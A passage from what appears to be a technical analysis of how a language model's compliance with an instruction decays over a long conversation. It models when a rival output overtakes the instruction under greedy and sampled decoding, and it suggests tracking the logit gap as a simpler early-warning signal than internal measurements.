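| 200 | 2.64 | 84% | 65% |
| 320 | 1.99 | 73% | 50% |
| 500 | 1.52 | 63% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 50% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 32% | 15% |

When the rival leads by 1, sampled compliance falls smoothly from 95% at token 100 to 50% near token 1,000. With greedy decoding, the model complies every time until about token 1,000 and never afterwards. This switch happens when the instruction's gradually shrinking effect becomes smaller than the rival's lead.

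When the rival leads by 2, the greedy output flips near token 320. The instruction adds the same amount at that token whatever the rival's lead, so a measurement of the instruction's trace alone couldn't tell whether the model was about to fail. The flip comes at

t = 100 × (4/lead)^(1/0.6)

The rival's lead can matter more than the exact rate of fading. With a lead of 1 and a rate of 0.6, the flip comes at about token 1,010. Changing the rate to 0.55 or 0.7, the ends of the typical range Xiang measured, moves the flip to about token 1,240 or 725. Doubling the lead while keeping the rate at 0.6 moves it to about token 320.

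Averaging over conversations can also hide sudden failures. If the rival's lead ranges from 0.5 to 3 across conversations, the greedy flips occur anywhere from about token 160 to token 3,200. Average compliance then falls gradually, even though each conversation fails all at once.

Sampled conversations can also fail suddenly if one violation leads to more. Suppose the rival leads by 1 and the model faces this choice every 100 tokens. By the fourth choice, at token 400, about 60% of conversations contain at least one violation, even though the model still complies 68% of the time at that choice. If the model keeps copying its first violation, more than half of the conversations will have failed permanently by token 400, long before the 50% point near token 1,000.

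Any of these failures can happen without the hidden states first becoming more variable, because none of them requires an attractor to lose stability. However, the gap between the two logits shrinks steadily beforehand, from 3 at token 100 to zero near token 1,000. Anyone who can see the model's next-token probabilities can track this gap without computing a Jacobian, so a more complicated internal measurement should have to predict failure better than the gap does.
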